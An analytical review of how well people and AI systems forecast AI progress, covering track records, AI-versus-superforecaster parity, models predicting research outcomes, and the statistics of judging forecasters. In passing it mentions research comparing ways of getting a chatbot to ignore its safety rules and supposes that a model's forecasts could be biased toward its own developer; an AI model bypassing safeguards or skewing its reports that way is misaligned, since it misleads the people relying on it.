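Forecasters' record also depends on which questions are chosen. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's measure all depend on the same few models, so they aren't three separate tests of a forecaster. The record would look more mixed with other questions from the same period, such as public concern and SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts were too high. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

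His verdict on company leaders is the weakest part. He says that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But a forecast that may take three times as long as stated is substantially wrong, and the same allowance would stretch "two to three years" to up to nine. He also compares different kinds of statement. Survey respondents gave numbers for fixed dates, whereas leaders mostly made broad claims, which a reader who knows what happened can choose to interpret more or less generously.

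In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, Jessica Taylor reached a less favorable result. She graded 12 public predictions about that year and judged nine false or mostly false because they overestimated AI progress. These included Dario Amodei's statement that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor used a convenience sample, and she warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Her findings are compatible with Todd's because ordinary forecasters gave numbers that were too low, while prominent enthusiasts overestimated progress.

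### The claimed Millennium Problem proof

Todd's most dramatic example comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027.

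In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the set. If the proof is correct, Todd's 7% earns a Brier score of 0.86 on that question, where the worst possible score is 1. But when he wrote in late October, mathematicians had not formally validated the proof, and he expected that validation could take several years. Until they validate it, the forecast's grade is pending. Mathematicians have found gaps in many announced proofs, and if they find one here that nobody can repair, the forecast stays open until its deadline.

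People could disagree about how a question resolves even if the proof is valid. If mathematicians accept the proof in 2029, a question about December 2027 could resolve differently depending on whether it uses the date the proof appeared or the date they accepted it. The LEAP wording also covers substantial assistance from AI, so a proof that people had to repair might count there but not on a question that requires AI to do all the work.

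One such outcome can't show that 7% was a bad estimate, since about one in 14 events with that probability should happen. The case against the forecasters is stronger if the claimed proof is counted with the hundreds of other important open problems that Todd reports AI had solved by October, though this too rests largely on OpenAI's account. Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. One entry in Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did.

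### When AI would match superforecasters

Several people and groups also predicted when AI would catch up with the best human forecasters:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted parity |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver, statistician | 2025 | in 10–15 years |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | 2025 | in 1–2 years |
| Trend line of the Forecasting Research Institute | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
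| LEAP superforecasters, median | published February 2026 | 2028 |
| LEAP experts, median | published February 2026 | 2030 |
| LEAP public, median | published February 2026 | 2033 |

Bastani and colleagues drew the trend line through ForecastBench scores and judged that Cowen was closer to being right than Silver. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, four months earlier than the line projected and well within its interval. The separate trend lines for dataset and market questions were about as accurate. On dataset questions, the projected date was June 2026, and AI systems matched the superforecasters in May. On market questions, the projected date was March, and the first system passed the superforecasters by July.

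So a straight-line extrapolation was more accurate than all three LEAP groups, even though they answered later and could have looked at it. The comparison is a little unfair to them. A superforecaster whose median was 2028 may still have thought 2026 quite possible. The panel also had to predict when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, not just match it, and in July the leading system's result could still easily have been due to luck. If beating the score requires a clear lead, the question remains open.

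Silver's forecast looks much too slow and Cowen's about right, but neither can be scored properly, because they made them on a podcast and Bastani and colleagues report no agreed test. The date of parity depends heavily on the test. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed results on past questions that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. In spring 2026, the best bots drew nearly level with the Metaculus Pros as a team, but most individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot. Someone who meant parity over longer horizons, or on questions with little data, could say that it hasn't arrived. The 2026 tournaments haven't refuted Metaculus's projection of mid-2027, because it was about plain models rather than specialised bots.

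Good Judgment objected to how the institute presented the LEAP dates. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment pointed out that the post left out an important qualification from the full report. Some forecasters thought the benchmark's fixed human score from 2024, data-heavy questions and many AI entries made an early AI win easier.

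The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, because readers of the post could easily have confused expecting AI to pass a particular test soon with expecting that it would soon forecast as well as people do. But the complaint doesn't make the superforecasters' date more accurate. If they thought the benchmark favoured AI, they had an extra reason to expect an early result, and their median was still 2028. Others thought the opposite. One superforecaster, whom Good Judgment quotes with approval, wrote that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". The institute announced likely parity less than five months after it published the survey.

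## How automated forecasters do on questions about AI

The best automated forecasters are nearly as accurate as the best people on general questions, but superforecasters also had excellent general records and still underestimated AI progress. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that language models' forecasting ability also depends on what people ask them. Questions about AI include whether a company will release a model by March, which of two training methods will work better, and when machines will do most human work, and the evidence on each kind is very different.

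### Live questions about AI

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists AI among its benchmark's subjects. The Hindustan Times reports that the summer Metaculus Cup included a question on whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Metaculus has broken down its results by question format but apparently not by subject, so there is no adequate measure of how accurate the bots are on live questions about AI.

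Scoring the AI questions in the contest with the Pros separately wouldn't help much. If ten of the 99 spring questions were about AI, the margin of error on the bot team's score for those ten would be about 11 points, compared with under 4 for the full set. One surprise could also decide the result. The bots gained about 475 points against the Pros on the question about a quarterly bot contest, which was about AI. In a set of ten, that question would have raised the bots' average by almost 50 points.

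Metaculus also runs the major models on most of its open questions, so a larger sample should be possible, but it would need to include people's forecasts on the same AI questions for comparison. The Hindustan Times describes the trading and tournament records of FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, but those records don't separate AI from other subjects either.

### Predicting which research idea will work

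There is much better data on whether models can predict the results of AI research. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The forecaster reads a description of each idea, without results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 newer pairs that human annotators had checked.

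The system compares each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it picks the winner both times. Training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% if the model guessed afresh each time, and 50% only if it picked the same idea both times. The untrained model may therefore have had some ability to pick winners, although Wen and colleagues say that untrained models did no better than random guessing. Part of the gain may come from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

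On research ideas, OpenAI's o3 did little or no better than the untrained GPT-4.1, even with the same search tool. Yet o3 came close to superforecasters on general questions as part of the AIA Forecaster, so skill at general forecasting doesn't seem to carry over to research ideas without further training.

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing and gave them 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two sets of answers were independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the result suggests that the system is better but doesn't settle it. The most accurate expert on each topic was right on 27 pairs in total, but this overstates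 the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues selected them using the same 45 pairs.

The test design was meant to limit the chance that the system had already seen the results. At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's published training cutoff of June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. In a stricter test on 33 pairs from unreleased research, the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The paper also doesn't give the share of these pairs in which the new idea beat the standard method, so a simple rule such as always picking the standard method might have done as well.

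The researchers also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, though it slightly favored longer descriptions. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong idea, but it still averaged 61%, so none of the shortcuts explains most of the system's success.

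A successor makes the same kind of forecast with a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters. These are the shares of pairs it got right in both orders:

| Model | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields, 2024 or later (705 pairs) | Test set from Wen and colleagues (1,750 pairs) |
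|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained to give only an answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

The small model's lead over GPT-5 nearly disappeared outside language processing. The main test may also be too easy, because its ideas date from the same years as the training ideas, and the data used to train the original models could have covered many of the results. On the third set, Mule and colleagues report beating the earlier system by 16 points, but they compare their model with the untrained version of that system. The trained version had scored 77% on a slightly smaller set.

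A trained model's reasons may be less reliable than its answers. After training, the version of Qwen3 in the table's second row often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Predicting a single experiment

Predicting how well an idea will do is harder than choosing the better of two ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the harder task with 1,173 experiments in which AI systems and people had tried to improve a machine-learning model. The forecaster reads the plan for an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same project and their scores, and predicts the next score. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the average change between earlier scores and capped at 2.

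Using the project's last score as the forecast gives an error of 0.608, and using its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because running the same experiment again gives a slightly different result. The best recent models had closed about half of the gap between the last-score method and this limit, which puts their error near 0.41. Jaffe and Sherburn extend the trend and project that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Human forecasters haven't been tested on this task, so it's unclear whether a good researcher would have a lower error than the models.

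Specialised training may help on questions about AI too. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learns from past runs to predict what a machine-learning program will output. The model was more accurate than two much larger models without that training, and more accurate than copying the result of the most similar past program.

AI agents can also forecast the results of experiments they propose. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 experiments based on seven papers and estimate how likely each was to pass a threshold the model had set. A separate program then tried to run all of them. The forecasts beat the base rate but weren't measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that was given only the paper and the plans. Working on a proposal apparently gave the agent little extra insight into whether the experiment would succeed.

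These skills are only part of forecasting AI progress. A model that can identify the better training method still has to predict when a lab will try it, how much computing power the lab will use, and whether the improvement will hold at a larger scale.

### Are AI forecasters too pessimistic about progress?

In November 2026, Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly" and wrote that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated its progress every year. His example was a forecast from the summer that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, which will look bad if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct. For other failures he cites Todd's comparison, which covers human forecasters, so there is much less evidence that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress than that human forecasters have.

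Alexander adds that some experts don't agree that there is a problem. Good forecasters can miss many times in a row if their questions all depend on the same thing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI progress will speed up, and 20 questions about benchmarks and revenue depend on whether it does. If it speeds up, she will have given a low probability to all 20 outcomes, even if 25% was exactly right.

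A forecaster who was too low every year would be harder to excuse, because she could have raised her forecasts after the first miss. But human forecasters haven't erred that consistently, and some of their benchmark forecasts for 2023 and 2025 were about right or too high.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether models predict that advances will come later than they do, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, into forecasting questions. One task was to name the month in which a result would become public. For results published after their training cutoffs, all six models tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4,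 the newest model.

However, the test includes only results that had appeared by March 2026, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would look too late. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so the results it was tested on all appeared within the next seven months. Suppose each of many possible advances was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months. A good forecaster would predict a month near the middle for each, but the test would include only the advances from the first seven months, which arrived after four months on average. The forecaster's predictions would seem more than eight months too late, compared with GPT-5.4's average error of 9.5 months.

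Another comparison in the paper has the same problem. Always guessing the average date of the results beat every model, but a forecaster couldn't have done that because nobody knew the average date in advance.

The results by subject don't suggest that AI is unusually hard to forecast. On a scale where naming the right month scores 1, the models averaged 0.48 for AI and 0.27 for biology, the same scores they would get by always being off by about 7 and 13 months, respectively. But they were worse at identifying the method behind an advance in AI than in most other fields.

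Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI results, giving both the same background material. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and also gave better dates. The researchers told participants to skip results they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o is also too old for these results to show how people compare with the forecasting systems of 2026.

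### Possible causes

A model whose training data ends before the latest advances may underestimate the next ones, but something else must also matter a lot to how late its forecasts are. The training cutoffs of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o are only two months apart, yet their median errors differ by 22 months.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by letting models search for material from before their cutoffs. This improved GPT-5.4's date score by only 0.07. Unrestricted search improved it by a further 0.44, which they call the "forecasting gap". Because unrestricted search can find the answer itself, even an excellent forecaster would have a large gap.

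Neither version gives a model the news from between the cutoff and the day of the forecast, which a live forecaster would have. One question in the paper comes closer, because it included the April 2026 record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The record was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. The models were wrong despite having an up-to-date figure, but this is a single question, and only an early result could have settled it before the paper came out.

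Models may also imitate people who are too cautious. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could pick up their views from its training data or from a search. Imitation would explain why human and AI forecasters made the same mistakes, but both groups might also have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. GPT-4.5 copied market prices almost exactly on ForecastBench, but that result covers all subjects and doesn't show that copying makes forecasts about AI too low.

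A lack of precedents is another possible cause. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters' main advantage over people is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. That advantage shrinks when an event has never happened before. Todd says his forecast for the Millennium Problems was too low partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. There were few earlier cases from which to estimate that gap.

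The lack of precedents matters most for forecasts of catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters caused by AI. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that such numbers don't come from any validated model or method. The project also covers smaller disasters, such as those causing a thousand deaths, and these are common enough that some of its forecasts may be checked. Good forecasts of small disasters wouldn't prove that the figures for the largest ones are right.

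Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and scores on established benchmarks. Both had histories to extrapolate, so a lack of precedents can't explain every error. A lack of precedents by itself should cause errors in both directions, rather than make forecasts consistently too low, unless forecasters treat "this has never happened" as a reason to expect that it won't.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same model several versions of each question. One version would include a summary of the latest AI results, and another would remove all human forecasts from the search results. Outdated knowledge is part of the problem if the summary makes the forecasts more accurate, and so is copying human forecasts if removing them does. To test the effect of missing precedents, they could compare errors on measures with long histories to errors on first-time events, both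 in AI and in other technologies. They would have to choose the questions in advance and wait for every deadline to pass, or early successes would again make the forecasts look too slow.

### Forecasts about a model's own developer

Many automated forecasters run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and many questions about AI concern the same companies. A developer could, even by accident, train its model in a way that makes its forecasts about the company too favourable. A model trained on many of its developer's announcements might also give them too much weight. Training that discourages a model from praising its developer could instead make the forecasts too unfavourable.

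One of the checks by Wen and colleagues comes close to measuring this. They added the names of ten famous laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas. Accuracy should have dropped noticeably if the system favoured famous names, but it did not. The system used an OpenAI model, but the published result combines all ten names, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's name had a special effect. The check also covered only comparisons of research ideas, and a model that is fair in those might still be biased about its developer's next release or safety record.

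Researchers could test directly whether models favour their own developers by asking models from several companies the same questions about all of those companies. Suppose OpenAI's model gives OpenAI's planned releases a 60% chance of arriving on time and Anthropic's 50%, while Anthropic's model gives both 55%. The 10-point gap in the OpenAI model's forecasts could be bias, but OpenAI might also be more punctual, and researchers would need the outcomes to tell which model was right. Until someone has done this with enough resolved questions, combining forecasts from different companies' models is a sensible precaution, though it won't help if all the models are too optimistic about the AI industry as a whole.

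## Why a short record does not identify good AI forecasters

The contests and surveys that graded people's forecasts about AI each had at most about ten resolved AI questions. That is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Most of the questions also depend on the same thing, how fast AI improves, so even a much longer list would be weaker evidence than its length suggests. Many forecasters have long records on other subjects, but it is unclear how well those records predict accuracy on AI questions.

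### How many questions it takes

A difference of 0.02 between two forecasters' expected Brier scores reflects a substantial difference in skill. Aldous (2019) shows in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that this expected gap equals the difference between their average squared errors, where an error is the distance between a forecast and the event's true probability. A gap of 0.02 therefore separates, for example, a forecaster who is typically off by 10 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.01) from one who is typically off by 17 (about 0.03).

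On any single question, luck can easily outweigh that gap. Assume that the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all:

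0.02 = 2.80 × 0.15 / √n.

This gives √n = 21, so *n* is about 440. A gap of 0.01 would take four times as many questions.

The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, but a realistic one. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that it can't be larger than the typical distance between the two forecasters' probabilities. If the errors of the two forecasters above are unrelated, their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so the limit is 0.20. The actual value is about 0.16 if true probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common.

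Shorter records still have some value. After 100 independent questions, the better forecaster will be ahead about 91% of the time, although her lead will be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. After ten questions, she will be ahead only about two times in three.

MacKay applies this reasoning to a contest he won in 2010, held in his university's mathematics department, to forecast the 64 matches of the football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over a runner-up who took probabilities from bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

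### Questions with a common cause

The calculation above assumes the questions are independent, but the outcomes of AI questions are often correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on the programming and research benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A single model that is better than expected can therefore prove a cautious forecaster wrong on several questions at once.

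Suppose the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. Averaging more questions reduces the luck that is specific to each one, but the luck they share remains. As a result, *n* questions provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, then 100 questions count as about nine, and 1,000 count as 9.9. No number of questions counts as more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/ρ. With ten independent questions, the standard error is 0.047, more than twice the gap of 0.02. To get the equivalent of 440 questions from a single period, the correlation would have to be below about 0.002.

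A correlation of 0.1 may sound high, but a simple example produces a higher one. Suppose fast and slow years for AI are equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which is coming. In a fast year, 70% of the thresholds that forecasters ask about are reached by the deadline, and in a slow year 30% are. The best forecast for every question is 50%, which always scores 0.25. A bullish forecaster says 70% every time without even reading the questions:

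| Year | Forecaster who says 50% | Forecaster who says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The bullish forecaster has a clearly worse score in the long run (lower scores are better). But in a fast year with 100 questions she leads by 0.04, and her lead will more often than not be significant in a test that treats the questions as independent. The correlation between questions in this example is 0.16, so the 100 questions provide only about as much information as six independent ones. A forecaster who always said 30% would look just as skilled in a slow year.

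Several years of results would help identify good forecasters if the pace of AI progress varied independently from year to year, but a trend can last for years. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Everyone who expected it to last did better on many questions in both 2025 and 2026, but that may reflect only one correct judgment.

A year of fast AI progress doesn't make every bullish forecast accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who predicted earlier dates for human-level AI were no more accurate than the rest.

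The correlation also depends on which forecasters are being compared. If two people expect equally fast AI progress, a fast year helps both of them and has little effect on the difference between their scores. A set of AI questions can then show which of them is better at judging details, such as which benchmark will rise most. It is much less useful for choosing between someone who expects fast progress and someone who expects slow progress, which is usually the choice people want help with.

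### Winning against hundreds of entrants

Luck matters more when you pick the winner of a large contest. Suppose 300 equally skilled people answer 100 questions, and luck typically moves each person's average score by 0.015. If their luck is independent, the winner will appear to be about 0.04 better than the average entrant, twice the gap in the earlier example. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adjusts the winning score on language model leaderboards for this same problem, known as the winner's curse.

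Aldous simulated a contest of the same size in which the contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. Each forecast was too high or too low at random. When two contestants differed in typical error by 5 points, the better one won about three-quarters of the time. Yet the winner of the whole contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the very best contestants never won.

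The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones scored worse on average, but their scores varied more. There were so many of them that a few happened to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

Skill probably matters more in real contests than in Aldous's original simulation. When he changed the simulation so that even the best contestant was off by 15 points, better forecasters did win more often, though someone outside the top few still often won. He also points out that real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas his simulated contestants erred independently.

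In another version of the simulation, which is closer to AI forecasting, half the contestants always forecast too high and half too low. When events happened about as often as their true probabilities implied, someone near the top in true accuracy was likely to win. When many more or many fewer events happened, some of the biased contestants did better. A fast year for AI has this kind of lopsided outcome.

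Contestants can also exploit luck. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. In a contest about AI, an obvious gamble is to answer every question as if fast progress were certain.

The leaders are hard to tell apart even in contests with many questions on varied subjects. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the winning bot answered 288 questions and averaged 18.9 points, with a 95% interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The bot in tenth place averaged 13.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 18.6. Two bots further down had averages good enough for the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 questions, and Metaculus warned that they might just have been lucky.

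The usual check for luck is whether the winners do well again. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did, over hundreds of questions, so their skill is hard to dispute. A second contest about AI would be a weaker check if the same trend still drove the answers.

### Habits learned from short-term questions

Records on AI are so short that people may look to general forecasting records instead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by Sempere, himself a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives several reasons to be cautious about this. His main concern is that forecasters learn from questions that resolve quickly, and the habits they pick up may be wrong for questions about AI many years ahead.

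One forecasting habit is to assume that things will change more slowly than people expect. This works well on most short-term questions. Sempere suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change. They may also not know where their intuitions came from, which would make it hard to notice when an intuition no longer applies.

Sempere's example is a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. One person forecasts 2% every year and another forecasts 0%. There is an 82% chance that no pandemic happens in the first ten years, which would give the second person a perfect record. Even after a pandemic happens, the Brier score barely favors the first person. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the first person averages 0.0196 and the second 0.0200. Under the logarithmic score, by contrast, the second person's penalty is infinite.

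Metaculus similarly prompts its own bots to give the status quo extra weight, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions that resolve within months.

For AI, though, "status quo" can mean either the current level of ability or the current rate of growth. Suppose a measure of AI ability has been doubling every six months. A forecaster could expect it to stay where it is or to keep doubling. Over two weeks the two forecasts differ by only about 5%, so the choice hardly matters, but over three years they differ by a factor of 64. A forecaster who has learned from short questions that little changes may not have learned whether to hold the level or the growth rate constant.

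The effect of the sentence in the prompt is unknown. No published test seems to compare forecasts about AI with and without it, and a capable model may extrapolate the trend anyway. Sempere's argument describes what could go wrong, but it doesn't show that good short-term forecasters do worse than other people on long-term questions.

There is a good case for trusting superforecasters on AI. In a 2015 paper that Aldous quotes, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate across "a wide array of topics". They knew little about many of those topics beforehand, so much of their skill must lie in finding evidence, using base rates and judging how sure to be. Those skills should help with AI too.

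Specialist knowledge has often been less useful than people expect. In Tetlock's early research on political experts, specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, according to the summary in a follow-up paper, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Tetlock and colleagues also argue that anyone who gives no weight to a good record must be certain that some sudden change has made it worthless.

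This is a strong argument for giving general records some weight, but it doesn't establish how much. Superforecasters proved themselves mostly on political and economic topics, and when forecasts about AI came due, they had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-term forecasting is difficult to study because old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collects the relevant data any more. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky hits.

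Tetlock later found some evidence in his own files. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked 47 forecasters for the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions would secede. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all of these forecasts (lower is better):

| Subject and horizon | Always forecasting no change | Specialists | Other forecasters |
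|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups did better at 10 and 25 years than always forecasting no change, so some skill at long-term forecasting is possible. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also did better than the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers, compared with 52% from the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

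The evidence for the nuclear specialists is weaker than it looks. There were only 15 of them, and the researchers treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate results when testing for significance. All ten "yes" outcomes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. A specialist who had judged those three countries correctly would score well on all ten, so these outcomes, like AI questions that share a cause, are not independent.

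Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Most countries' borders and nuclear status stay the same for decades, so forecasters do better if they give extra weight to the status quo. But the most important measures of AI have been changing quickly. The researchers ask whether the best forecasters had adapted to ordinary conditions and would be surprised by extreme events.

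The two groups' forecasts of nuclear war show how much a track record can depend on one event. In 1997, the specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. There was no attack, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help in choosing a long-term forecast.

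### Experts or generalists

The results on nuclear weapons and borders suggest that expertise helps more with some subjects than others. Tetlock and colleagues think a likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while secession depends on politics, which is less well understood. AI questions include both kinds, so experts may have more of an advantage in forecasting what the next generation of models can do than in forecasting how governments, companies and the public will react.

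Many AI experts may have joined the field because they already expected fast progress. Suppose half of the people who look at the evidence expect fast progress and half expect slow progress, and the first group is four times as likely to work on AI. Then 80% of people in the field will expect fast progress, even though the evidence was evenly balanced. Experts might also expect fast progress because they know more, and after a few fast years they would have the same good record under either explanation. Surveys can add to this selection effect, as AI Digest's probably did by recruiting mainly from its own audience.

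Working on a danger doesn't always lead people to exaggerate it. The nuclear specialists had a professional reason to expect proliferation, yet they overestimated it less than the other forecasters did. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The same could be true of AI experts, but that would have to be tested on AI forecasts.

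Generalists have less reason to favour a particular view of AI, but they may not know the field well enough. A good overall record can hide this. If a forecaster answered 1,000 questions and was 20 percentage points too low on each of the 50 about AI, but unbiased on the rest, her forecasts would be only 1 point too low on average. She would look well calibrated to anyone who didn't score the AI questions separately.

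Sempere cites the writer Dan Luu, who reviewed old predictions and found that the more accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This suggests looking for experts who habitually check their own forecasts, though the review covers different subjects and there may be few such people in AI.

Generalists are a selected group too. Sempere notes that his colleagues at Samotsvety were relatively bullish about AI transforming the world, while the forecasters chosen by the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament were more bearish. Both groups had forecast other subjects well, so someone who trusts people with good general records will get a different answer depending on which group they ask.

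## Ways to judge forecasters before questions resolve

Waiting for enough independent AI questions to resolve could take many years, so researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasters without knowing the outcomes. They can compare forecasters with one another, give them tests, or check whether their probabilities are consistent. They can also look for a few questions that resolve early and on which people with rival views of AI disagree. These methods haven't settled which forecasters to trust, and Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute still listed finding accurate forecasters on AI among the field's "big challenges" in a comment on the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*.

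### Predicting another team's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn a reward for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong records, splitting them into two separate teams, and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. This works even for questions that can never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would save.

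Suppose the question is whether AI will do most scientific research by 2040. The five members of the other team say 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%, so their median is 5%. Ann says 6% and Raj says 25%. Ann's squared distance from the median is 0.0001 and Raj's is 0.04, so Ann scores much better.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this should reward accuracy because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to agree on. But they could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all do no work and say zero, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all build a serious model and say 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by acting differently alone.

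The paper's solution needs at least one person whom the others know will always work hard. It also assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer, which is doubtful for AI, where careful people reach very different answers. Published forecasts also make it easy for teams to agree without doing the work, since both could copy the Metaculus date for AGI.

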